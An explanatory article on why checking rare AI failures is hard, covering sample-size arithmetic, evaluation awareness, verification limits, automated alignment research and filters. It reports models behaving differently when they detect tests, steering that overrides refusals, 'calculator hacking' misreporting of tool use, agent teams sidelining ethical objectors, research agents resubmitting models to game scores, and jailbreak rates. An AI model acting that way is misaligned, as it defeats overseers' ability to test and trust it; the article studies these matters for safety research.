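The method cut the toxicity rate measured by a classifier from 4.2% to 0.5% for Gemma2-2B and from 5.8% to 0.7% for Llama3-8B. The best competing method reached 0.7% and 1.2%, but the reported margins overlap. General knowledge scores fell by 1.8 points for Gemma and 0.8 for Llama. The same controller was slightly better than its competitors at making models comply with harmful requests. It overrode Qwen2.5-14B's refusals 92.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for ordinary steering.

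## Why checking the whole takes more than checking a target

The feedback controller cut toxic replies in Gemma2-2B from 4.2% to 0.5%. A tester could confirm a drop of that size with about 260 replies from each version of the model. The tester would need about three million replies, none of them toxic, to show that the rate had fallen below one in a million.

### What each claim costs to test

Suppose an operator wants to show that a change raised the share of formal answers from p₁ = 10% to p₂ = 30%. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of catching a real effect, the operator needs this many answers from each version:

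n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two shares. The top comes to (1.11 + 0.46)² ≈ 2.46 and the bottom is 0.04, so n is about 62. The result doesn't depend on how many other things the model does.

Putting a limit on a failure works differently. As in the search for reachable outputs, n independent trials all miss an event of probability p with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that a failure is rarer than p, this has to be below 5%:

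n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

A limit of one in a million requires about 3 million trials. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter two-sided version of the calculation, which gives 3.7 million.

To pass reliably, a model must fail much less often than the limit allows. A model that fails on average once in 3 million trials has only a 37% chance of passing the test, which allows no failures. For a 90% chance, its true failure rate must be about one in 28 million. A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million trials.

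Adding more kinds of failure to the list costs less than one might expect. Suppose a tester grades every trial for 1,000 kinds of failure, each of which really occurs slightly more often than once in a million. By luck, about 50 of them won't appear in 3 million trials, and the tester will wrongly clear them. To keep the chance of even one wrong clearance below 5%, the tester can allow each kind a chance of 0.005%, which takes about 9.9 million trials. (If none of the 1,000 kinds appears at all, 3 million trials are enough, because the tester can treat them as a single kind of failure.)

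| Claim | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| A feature rose from 10% to 30% | 62 per version |
| A feature rose from 1% to 2% | about 2,300 per version |
| A failure is rarer than one in 1,000 | about 3,000, all clean |
| A failure is rarer than one in a million | about 3 million, all clean |
| Each of 1,000 failures is rarer than one in a million | about 10 million, all clean |
| A failure is rarer than one in a billion | about 3 billion, all clean |

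A failure rate of one in a million may still be too high. People query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. At a billion uses a day, that rate means 1,000 daily failures. To show that N uses will produce fewer than one failure on average, a tester has to show that the failure rate is below 1/N. That takes about 3N trials without a failure, or three times as many trials as the uses they cover.

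### High scores and consistent answers

Small error rates also add up when a task requires many correct answers in a row. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related prompts. The researchers ran each prompt six times on 18 models and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

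The best five models got 96 to 98% right on a single try but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra, the top model, by 6.6 percentage points on the first measure and 29.4 points on the second.

If errors were independent, Astra's single-try score of 97.8% would imply about 70% (0.978^16) on the stricter measure. It scored 92.4% because it tended to get the same prompts wrong every time. Repeating a prompt therefore revealed few new errors. Changing the prompt revealed more, since failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of its 108 runs failed. The other three prompts had only 11 failed runs in total, so testing only those three would have given little warning of the failures on the fourth.

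The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in their test panel had failed, so these figures don't estimate everyday error rates. People working individually answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, below the best models' single-try scores, but nobody tested people for consistency.

### Why the sample sizes are optimistic

The 3/p rule assumes that the trials are drawn at random from the situations in which people will use the model. Suppose a model fails once in 10 million ordinary requests and once in 10,000 difficult ones. If 0.1% of the test requests are difficult, the overall failure rate is one in 5 million. For a customer whose requests are 5% difficult, it is about one in 200,000, or 25 times as high. Reliability therefore depends on the user. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes this point and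 also separates the probability of a failure from its expected severity, since a low failure rate is not enough if each failure is a disaster.

Some users also look for failures on purpose, and random sampling doesn't measure what they can find. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), alignment research has to show that nobody can make a system do certain things, while mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do.

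The rule also holds only if the tester recognizes every failure. If a detector catches only half of them, the tester needs 6 million clean trials instead of 3 million. If it misses one kind of failure completely, no number of trials will reveal it. False alarms are a problem too. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to grade answers, and an audit by a second model found that about 0.3% of all runs were possibly correct answers marked wrong. That rate is good enough for their exam, but in a test of 3 million trials it would produce about 9,000 doubtful failures for someone to review.

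Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The late o3 checkpoint broke far fewer promises when it believed its grader rewarded honesty, and a model that can detect a safety test might adjust its behavior similarly. More trials of the same kind would only measure its test behavior more precisely.

### Forecasts from real conversations

OpenAI has tried to reduce two of these problems by testing new models on old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models.

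These simulations looked much more like real use than traditional tests did. When asked whether transcripts came from tests, GPT-5.2 said yes for 98.9 to 100% of traditional tests, 5.4% of real conversations, and a similar share of simulated ones. A model can therefore tell the difference when asked, but this doesn't show that it always notices or acts on it. In traditional alignment tests, the tested model explicitly mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 1.2 to 26.8% of samples.

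For misbehaviors whose rate changed by at least half, the simulations predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. Forecasts of the rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulated and real software, some of which they have since fixed.

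The method still depends on its graders and on future users behaving like past ones. It can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Other researchers have found ways to estimate rare failures with far fewer trials. Each method replaces the missing trials with an assumption or with extra access to the model.

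*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from small tests to large deployments. A prompt the model nearly always refuses may still have a tiny probability of producing a harmful answer. For some behaviors, the paper calculates that probability from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for the model to produce the answer. It then examines how the probability for the worst prompt grows as the number of prompts increases.

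The method assumes that the logarithm of the worst prompt's probability of eliciting the behavior shrinks toward zero by a constant factor for each tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 elicits the behavior with a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 with a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has gone from −8 to −6, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to −4.5 and then to about −3.4, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should elicit the behavior about once in 2,400 attempts.

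When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the later ones, and that the worst cases follow the pattern seen in the ten highest-risk test prompts. A new kind of attack could break both assumptions.

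Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about one in a million takes 10 million ordinary trials. They reduce this number by using the fact that failures cluster. When they gave models school math problems with changing names and numbers, 82% of one model's failures on one type of problem involved the fraction 2/7. A tester who knows this can include that fraction ten times as often and count each failure involving it as a tenth of a failure. The tester then sees many more failures, and the estimate stays correct on average. Kim and colleagues' program learns such patterns by itself, and in the best case it needed 156 times fewer trials.

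Kim and colleagues' method has to find some failures before it can learn where they cluster. They left out combinations of model and problem type for which they observed too few failures. The method also needs problems with known answers that a program can vary systematically, which is much easier to arrange for arithmetic than for medical advice.

Angell and colleagues apply the same kind of weighting to harmful answers. They use activation steering to make an unsafe version of the model, sample from it, and weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. This method can estimate a failure rate near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The weights correct for the difference between the two models, so steering is useful for testing even though its side effects are hard to control.

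Their results also show how little a single answer reveals. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests without special tricks. When it gave its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied harmfully at least once for 74% of them. Harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of harmful compliance by orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not apply to another. The method requires access to the model's parameters and a reliable judge of harm.

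Outsiders who can only send prompts and read replies can reach a rare event through a series of more common ones, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and so on, then six such steps reach a one-in-a-million event without a million trials. At each step, the tester uses the prompts that passed the threshold to generate new ones for the next. This works for problems with degrees of severity, such as excessive length or repetition, but would not work for a failure that gives no partial warning.

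The probabilities also apply only to an artificial set of prompts, which Eshra and colleagues generate using another model's token vectors. They state that the results are not estimates of how often people will encounter the behavior.

### Proofs for neural networks

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Take a tiny network with one input x and the output

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

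Each "max" is a ReLU, a common kind of unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. When x is below 0, both units output 0 and y = 0. When x is between 0 and 1, y = x. When x is above 1, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. These three cases cover every possible input, so they prove that y always stays between 0 and 1, which testing a billion individual inputs would not do.

The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, although many cases are easy.

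Transformers can be harder to check. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers in which each attention head attends to exactly one position in the text. It proves that deciding whether two of these always behave the same is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the transformers. Ordinary language models combine information from many positions, and another 2026 result shows that verification is undecidable for some models of this kind if their numerical precision has no fixed limit.

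A question is undecidable if no procedure can answer it correctly in every case, however long the procedure runs. In the classic argument about ordinary programs, a checker that could decide, for any program, whether it ever prints a forbidden word could also be used to decide whether any given program ever finishes. We would remove the program's print commands and add a final line that prints the word. The new program would print the word if and only if the original would have finished. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it finishes, so no such checker can exist.

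### Does this mean nobody can check a given system?

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) draws a sweeping conclusion from such results, presenting five lines of mathematical proof as an "airtight case" that alignment is impossible. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) is more careful. It collects many of the same kinds of results and argues that nobody can give general guarantees for AI systems in open-ended use, but concedes that these are worst-case results and that narrow goals can be achievable under restricted conditions.

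The theorems show that every procedure fails on some system, but another procedure may still work on that system. No procedure can determine for all programs whether they finish, but a program that prints "hello" and stops obviously does. The small ReLU network belongs to a class for which verification is NP-complete, but three lines of algebra were enough to verify it. Showing that a particular language model cannot be checked would therefore require an argument about that model or about how developers build such models.

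Undecidability also depends on unlimited resources. A chatbot with fixed numerical precision, a limited context and a maximum reply length has a finite number of possible behaviors, so a computer could in principle check all of them. In practice, there are too many to check. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens, so any feasible proof has to exploit some structure in the model. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), researchers have done little work on verifying transformers.

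*The Alignment Trap* argues that its impossibility results also hold, under general conditions, for systems allowed a small rate of error. But sampling can test a limit on the failure rate without analyzing the model. If 3 million random trials from a fixed pattern of use show no failures and the detector works, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, however complicated the network is. The difficulty lies in meeting these testing conditions, not in computational complexity.

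Testers can also prove some things about a restricted question. Nazeri and colleagues fix one prompt and one detector of harm, then search the tree of possible answers and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. Given the detector, the true probability of harm is certain to be at least this total. To show that the model is safe enough, the tester still needs an upper limit, which usually comes from sampling.

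A more ambitious proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, combines a model of the world, a precise safety specification and a verifier that checks the system against both. Großmann replies that its guarantees are only as good as the specification and the world model, and that an accurate world model is a lot to assume in an open environment. This objection is fair for a general assistant but has less force for a system that controls a well-understood machine or can take only a few approved actions.

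### Models that no finite test can tell apart

Even with unlimited computing power, test results alone might fit two very different models. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, assumes that the tester observes only a finite set of interactions, that the possible models include ones that react to signs of being tested, and that at least two possible models behave identically throughout the test but differently elsewhere. The paper proves that, under these assumptions, no test of this kind can show which of those two models the tester has.

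The proof is short because the last assumption contains most of the conclusion. The million-row lookup table described earlier meets the first and last assumptions without any awareness of tests. Santos-Grueiro also describes how the difference could arise systematically, and says that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent crosses a grid with deadly lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but only half of the layouts in real use do. One possible agent always avoids lava, while another avoids it when it sees many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Both pass every test. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small Llama model to behave similarly, complying when a prompt clearly signaled an evaluation and less reliably when the signal was only implied.

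The obvious remedy in the grid example is to draw the test layouts at random from real use. About half would then lack guardrails, and the reckless agent would soon fail. A finite random test can't prove that two models are the same everywhere, but it can give an upper bound on how often they differ. So the theorem rules out certainty about a model's underlying aims, but not statistical claims about its behavior.

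Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behavior can change between testing and use. If I is the information, in nats, that the model has about whether it is being tested or used, no event's probability can differ between the two by more than √(2I). With I = 0.02, the largest possible difference is 20 percentage points. Keeping the difference below one in a million would require I to be below 5 × 10⁻¹³, and no real test could be shown to be that realistic. With a more realistic test, the limit can therefore give useful assurance about common behavior, but almost none about rare catastrophes. For a test that the model can reliably recognize, the limit exceeds 100 points, so it doesn't rule out any difference.

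### Why checks on parts don't add up

Developers can sometimes check each part of a system and add up the failure rates instead of checking the whole. If each of ten parts fails at most once in a million uses, at most one use in 100,000 will involve a failed part. This limit holds only if each part was tested on the kind of input the other parts will give it, and it covers only failures of individual parts. The whole system can cause harm even when every part works correctly. Großmann cites research showing that a person can combine several individually safe answers to obtain harmful information.

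Teams of AI agents provide experimental evidence. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), by Shen, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic and two partner institutions, compared single agents with teams built from the same model on ten business problems and two programming tasks. The business problems were inspired by US enforcement actions and included making a regional bank more profitable. The first programming task was to build a news recommender that maximized views, using data in which false stories tended to be more popular. The second was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis while keeping costs down.

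With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones. In the consulting tasks, ethics meant following the principles Anthropic trained the model to follow. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the single agents' proposals 0.72. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about 22% of the gap in the automatic grader's scores.

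The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, when a manager agent split a task into pieces, the agents working on narrow pieces often lost sight of ethical constraints that weren't in their instructions. Second, agents that did object often had no effect. In the consulting teams, other agents ignored the objectors' emails and then stopped including them. In one programming run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation, and the agent reviewing it approved the plan even though it had built a more balanced system itself.

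Giving the teams a better model helped in some cases. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05 in the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but the 0.14 gap in news recommendation did not change. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. The scenarios also deliberately set profit against ethics, so these gaps aren't estimates of what happens in ordinary office work. Großmann also points out that studies of this kind don't establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The experiment does establish that a good score for one agent may not carry over to a team, so developers have to test the team as well.

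Checks on parts can support a claim about the whole if they are designed to fit together. Each check, or certificate, has to cover how its part responds to imperfect input as well as how it behaves when everything before it has worked. Suppose one stage of a system can be off by up to 0.1, and the next can triple any error it receives and add up to 0.05 of its own. The final error can't exceed 3 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) develops a theorem of this type, which combines three kinds of local certificate into one limit for a whole chain of language-model steps. The mathematics is sound, but one certificate depends on an inequality that the inputs don't always satisfy. In the paper's tests, the inequality held for 98 to 100% of long paragraphs but for only 20 to 30% of short adversarial queries.

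## How far control has been extended beyond one target

If most of the harm from a model comes from a few dozen known kinds of failure, and AI can find a fix for each that takes little work and holds up in new situations, then fixing them one at a time might come close to controlling the model's overall behavior. An operator may then not need a proof about everything the model could do. Recent experiments support parts of this argument.

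### AI agents against ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that devised training methods against ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks, and the agents shared their scores and code. The rules banned training on benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model, and a monitoring model checked the code before each run.

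The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed, and the overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, whereas an ordinary average would give 63%. An agent therefore couldn't win by perfecting two benchmarks and neglecting the third.

The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. On deception, Anthropic reports an average of 85% across several runs, compared with 20% for proposals by six experienced human researchers.

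That comparison favors the agents, because it matches their best method out of more than 150 attempts against the average human proposal. Picking the best of so many noisy scores also favors lucky results. The humans had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. Anthropic also says the agents' best method for deception did 20% better than the best human one, which implies that the best human proposal closed roughly two-thirds of the gap. Even so, the agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which humans submitted ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans received $150.

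### Did the fixes generalize?

Each of the ten failures had one benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. Some of these hidden tests were close to the visible ones, such as new games from the same collection for power seeking. Others were quite different, such as the one for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. There the agents worked on text puzzles, while the hidden test used an agent with tools.

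Chen and colleagues also ran Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test. The selected methods improved the results for almost every failure. The gains on the hidden benchmarks held when the same methods were applied to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though none had more than 14 billion parameters.

When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. Operators seem to identify the underlying behavior better with several different measures of the same failure than with one, if they have the resources to build them.

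Fixing one failure may worsen another, so Chen and colleagues had agents work on all ten together for a week on each of two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The agents reduced the ten failures jointly.

They then had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of Anthropic's alignment training. They rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten failures, made the model more aware of being tested, or made it refuse more harmless requests. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the winning method used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

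This result is impressive, but the 65% is little evidence of transfer to other tests because Petri was now the target itself. Anthropic also notes that its production training covers problems outside the ten, such as political bias.

### What the ten fixes leave open

Anthropic's summary says the methods improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities", but the full report gives weaker support for that claim. The researchers tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions, but the instruction test used only 200 prompts. With so few prompts, a method could lower the score by about 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass.

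The methods probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. Scores for this fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of those drops could be noise, but if the training had no real effect, the chance of all ten falling would be about one in 1,000. That estimate treats the ten results as independent, which is only roughly true because some of the fixes started from the same model. Nobody measured the effect on abilities outside the three tests.

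The benchmarks contained about 200 examples on average. By the 3/p rule, a model that passed all 200 could still fail up to 1.5% of the time on similar inputs. The method also needs an existing benchmark, so, like inoculation prompting, it can't prevent surprises such as OpenAI's goblins.

It is also unclear how long the fixes would last. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer who applied them early would usually do afterwards.

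The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 were included in the reported results. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where they often stated their intentions, but future agents might not state theirs.

### Judging research without an answer key

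In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls problems like these "number-go-up tasks". Anyone can check whether the number went up, so even an untrusted AI can do the work, but people still have to decide which numbers matter.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to that decision. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers confidently scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

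The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and with many models in the comparison, one such score isn't strong evidence of skill. Fable 5 agreed on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues suspect that models comparing two answers to the same question give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

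Newer models haven't clearly improved. Sarah Wang reran TASTE in November and reported that two newer models scored near chance and Astra scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). With 92 pairs, though, a score must be below about 40% to be clearly worse than guessing.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong. The researchers' estimated agreement with each other was only 53% before they discussed their judgments. *TasteVal* (2026), which scores judgments about experiments by how the experiments turned out, found that the best model beat human experts. So current models may have good research judgment where results can correct them but poor judgment where only opinion can, which is mostly the case when choosing what to measure in a whole system.

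### Training on principles or character

A developer can also try to replace the list of failures with general principles, or with a description of the character the model should have, and train the model to act accordingly. In one version, the model drafts an answer, criticizes it against a principle, revises it, and learns from the revision. In another, called deliberative alignment, the model practices reasoning about the relevant principles before it acts.

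Extending control beyond one target relies on the same kind of generalization that caused the problems described earlier. If training on insecure code makes a malicious persona more likely in every conversation, training on honest conduct might make an honest one more likely. In 2023, Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic tested this idea with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". Their largest models generalized from it and became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, though more detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

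Apollo Research and OpenAI ran a stricter test in 2025. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 on a short set of principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, o3's reasoning often included statements that it was being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert actions, so the improvement may be smaller in ordinary use.

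Other results described above are similarly mixed. OpenAI's training on good traits improved results on most evaluations but worsened them on a few, and Claude Opus 4.1 followed Anthropic's principles much less well in a team than on its own. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

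Training a model on principles can change many behaviors at once, mostly in the intended direction. This is more than steering a narrow target usually achieves, and it weakens the claim that operators can influence only one thing at a time. But it does not establish a limit on how badly the model might behave in untested cases.

### Four guarantees with narrow terms

Four other methods do give guarantees by making narrower claims. An operator can promise less about the behavior, cover fewer inputs, or protect against only some of the people or programs that try to extract information from a system.

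| Method | What it guarantees | Where the guarantee holds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear erasure | Linear readers can't detect a concept | The data that the operator fitted the eraser to | Loss of related information |
| Control of proportions | A feature appears in a chosen share of outputs | The chosen prompts, as a detector counts the feature | More computing, or an inexact share |
| External filter | Nothing the filter flags gets through | Whatever the filter recognizes | Blocking harmless material |
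| Limit on preference shift | The predicted change in users stays within bounds | Users who respond as the user model predicts | Possibly lower engagement |

### Erasing a concept exactly

The first method comes from *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure. Suppose an operator wants to remove information about gender from a model's activations. If the average activations for women and men are equal, no linear predictor of gender can do better than always giving the same guess, under any convex measure of error.

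If two groups have the same average activation and the measure of error is convex, a constant guess predicts the group at least as well as any linear predictor. A linear predictor's average prediction for each group depends only on that group's average activation, so it gives both groups the same average prediction. Because the measure of error is convex, replacing each group's predictions with that average never increases the expected error.

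For a concept with two values, LEACE replaces the activation x with

x − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d,

where μ is the overall average and Σ describes how the coordinates vary together. The fraction in brackets is exactly 1 higher at μ₁ than at μ₀, so LEACE subtracts one more d from the women's average than from the men's, which makes the two equal.

Directional ablation with the same d also makes the averages equal, but LEACE does it with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods are the same when the activations average zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance. Real activations rarely meet these conditions, so ablation usually changes them more than necessary.

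The main limit of LEACE is that it only prevents linear classifiers from recovering a concept. For example, a coordinate could be 0 for every man, 1 for half the women and −1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so LEACE leaves the coordinate unchanged, and it doesn't help a linear classifier tell men from women. A classifier that squares the coordinate can separate the groups perfectly. The later layers of a neural network aren't linear, so in principle they can recover an erased concept too.

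*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information about an attribute remains after erasure. The researchers erased attributes such as smiling from the embeddings (lists of numbers that summarize an image) that four vision models produced for photographs of faces. They scored each reader by the chance that it ranks a random image with the attribute above one without it, so guessing scores 50%. On the data used for fitting, linear readers scored exactly 50%, as the theorem requires. On new images they scored about 54 to 55%, and small neural networks scored 86 to 90%. The experiments used image models, so the exact figures may not apply to language models.

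### What erasure costs

Erasing a concept from a model's activations can reduce its accuracy only slightly. In *LEACE*, when gender was erased from the last layer of the language model BERT, its accuracy at identifying people's professions from short biographies fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. A measure of the difference in accuracy between men and women also fell, from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the erased data, it was still biased, and the measure rose to 0.158.

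Erasing information the model relies on harms its predictions much more. The same researchers removed linear information about parts of speech at every layer of several language models. LLaMA-7B's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Pythia-6.9B did worse than a predictor based only on how common each token is.

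He and colleagues proved that some of this loss is unavoidable when the concept is related to the task. In their chest X-ray example, the task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the operator wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. In their data, about 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

Global erasure gives both groups the same average on every linear score, including a score for collapsed lungs, so it has to lower the scores of patients with tubes, many of whom really are ill. On the same ranking measure, the best linear detector fell from 91% to 73%, and it became worse at recognizing treated patients than untreated ones. A small neural network lost only about 2 points because it could still use the information that LEACE had made unavailable to linear detectors.

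He and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee, under which the averages must be equal only among patients with the same diagnosis. The linear detector then loses about 4 points instead of 18. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the erased data reveals about as much about tubes as it does under LEACE. A reader can still guess from the diagnosis that a patient probably has a tube, but the hospital had already chosen to share information about the diagnosis.

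### Setting a share of the outputs

Khalifa and colleagues come closer to controlling aggregate behavior directly by using the exponential tilt to set how often a feature appears. "Half of the biographies are about women" is a property of many outputs together, so no single biography can satisfy or violate it.

The ideal tilted distribution hits the target exactly, but the model trained to imitate it raised the share of biographies about women only from about 7% to about 37%, against a target of 50%. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* presents a successor that instead accepts or rejects finished outputs, much like the ideal push described earlier, so the operator can increase accuracy by using more computing.

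The share also depends on a detector. Suppose the detector recognizes 95% of biographies of women but also labels 5% of biographies of men as being about women. A model writes about women 10% of the time, and the operator adjusts its output until the detector labels 50% of the biographies as being about women. The true share is only about 34%, because nearly a third of the biographies with that label are about men.

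Even with a perfect detector, the guarantee applies only to the mix of prompts the operator chose. A model could write about women in 90% of nurse biographies and 10% of engineer biographies and still average 50% if the two prompts were equally common. An operator who cares about each profession has to set a separate target for each.

### Filters outside the model

X's 48-hour limit works as a strict filter because software can read the age of a post exactly. A filter for dangerous biological advice has to recognize such advice, so it guarantees only that nothing it flags gets through. Conditional steering has the same weakness, since its gate sometimes opened for the wrong prompts. But the filter's guarantee holds for untested inputs and doesn't depend on what the main model has learned.

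That independence proved useful with GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether the model would refuse to help people evade biological screening. With OpenAI's external classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused. Earlier OpenAI models had refused under the same conditions, so changes to the model had apparently weakened its own refusals. All the versions with full production safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in that test.

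In 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters built from classifiers trained on written rules about allowed and forbidden content. The filters cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 3.8 million extra refusals a day for a system handling a billion messages daily.

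A second filter helps only by catching harmful answers that the first one misses. Two filters that each miss 1% of harmful answers would together miss one in 10,000 if their errors were independent. If both miss the same answers, for example because of the same unusual wording, together they still miss 1%.

A filter can also undo another guarantee. Suppose a model writes exactly half of its biographies about women, and a filter wrongly blocks 10% of those and 2% of the rest. The share about women then falls to about 48% of the biographies users receive. To keep both guarantees, the operator would have to set the share among the biographies that pass the filter.

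### Limiting how far a feed shifts its users

The last guarantee concerns a system's effects on people. A recommender that optimizes for long-term engagement can raise its score by making users easier to please, and one that optimizes only for the next click can also change their preferences without anyone intending it. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) proposes estimating such changes before release. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge measured effects on people who were already using its rankers.

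The method first learns from past interactions how users' preferences would probably change under different ranking policies. The operator then defines a "trust region" of policies believed to be safe and trains the recommender to stay within it. In the experiments, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulative behavior, such as making users more predictable, while still producing engagement.

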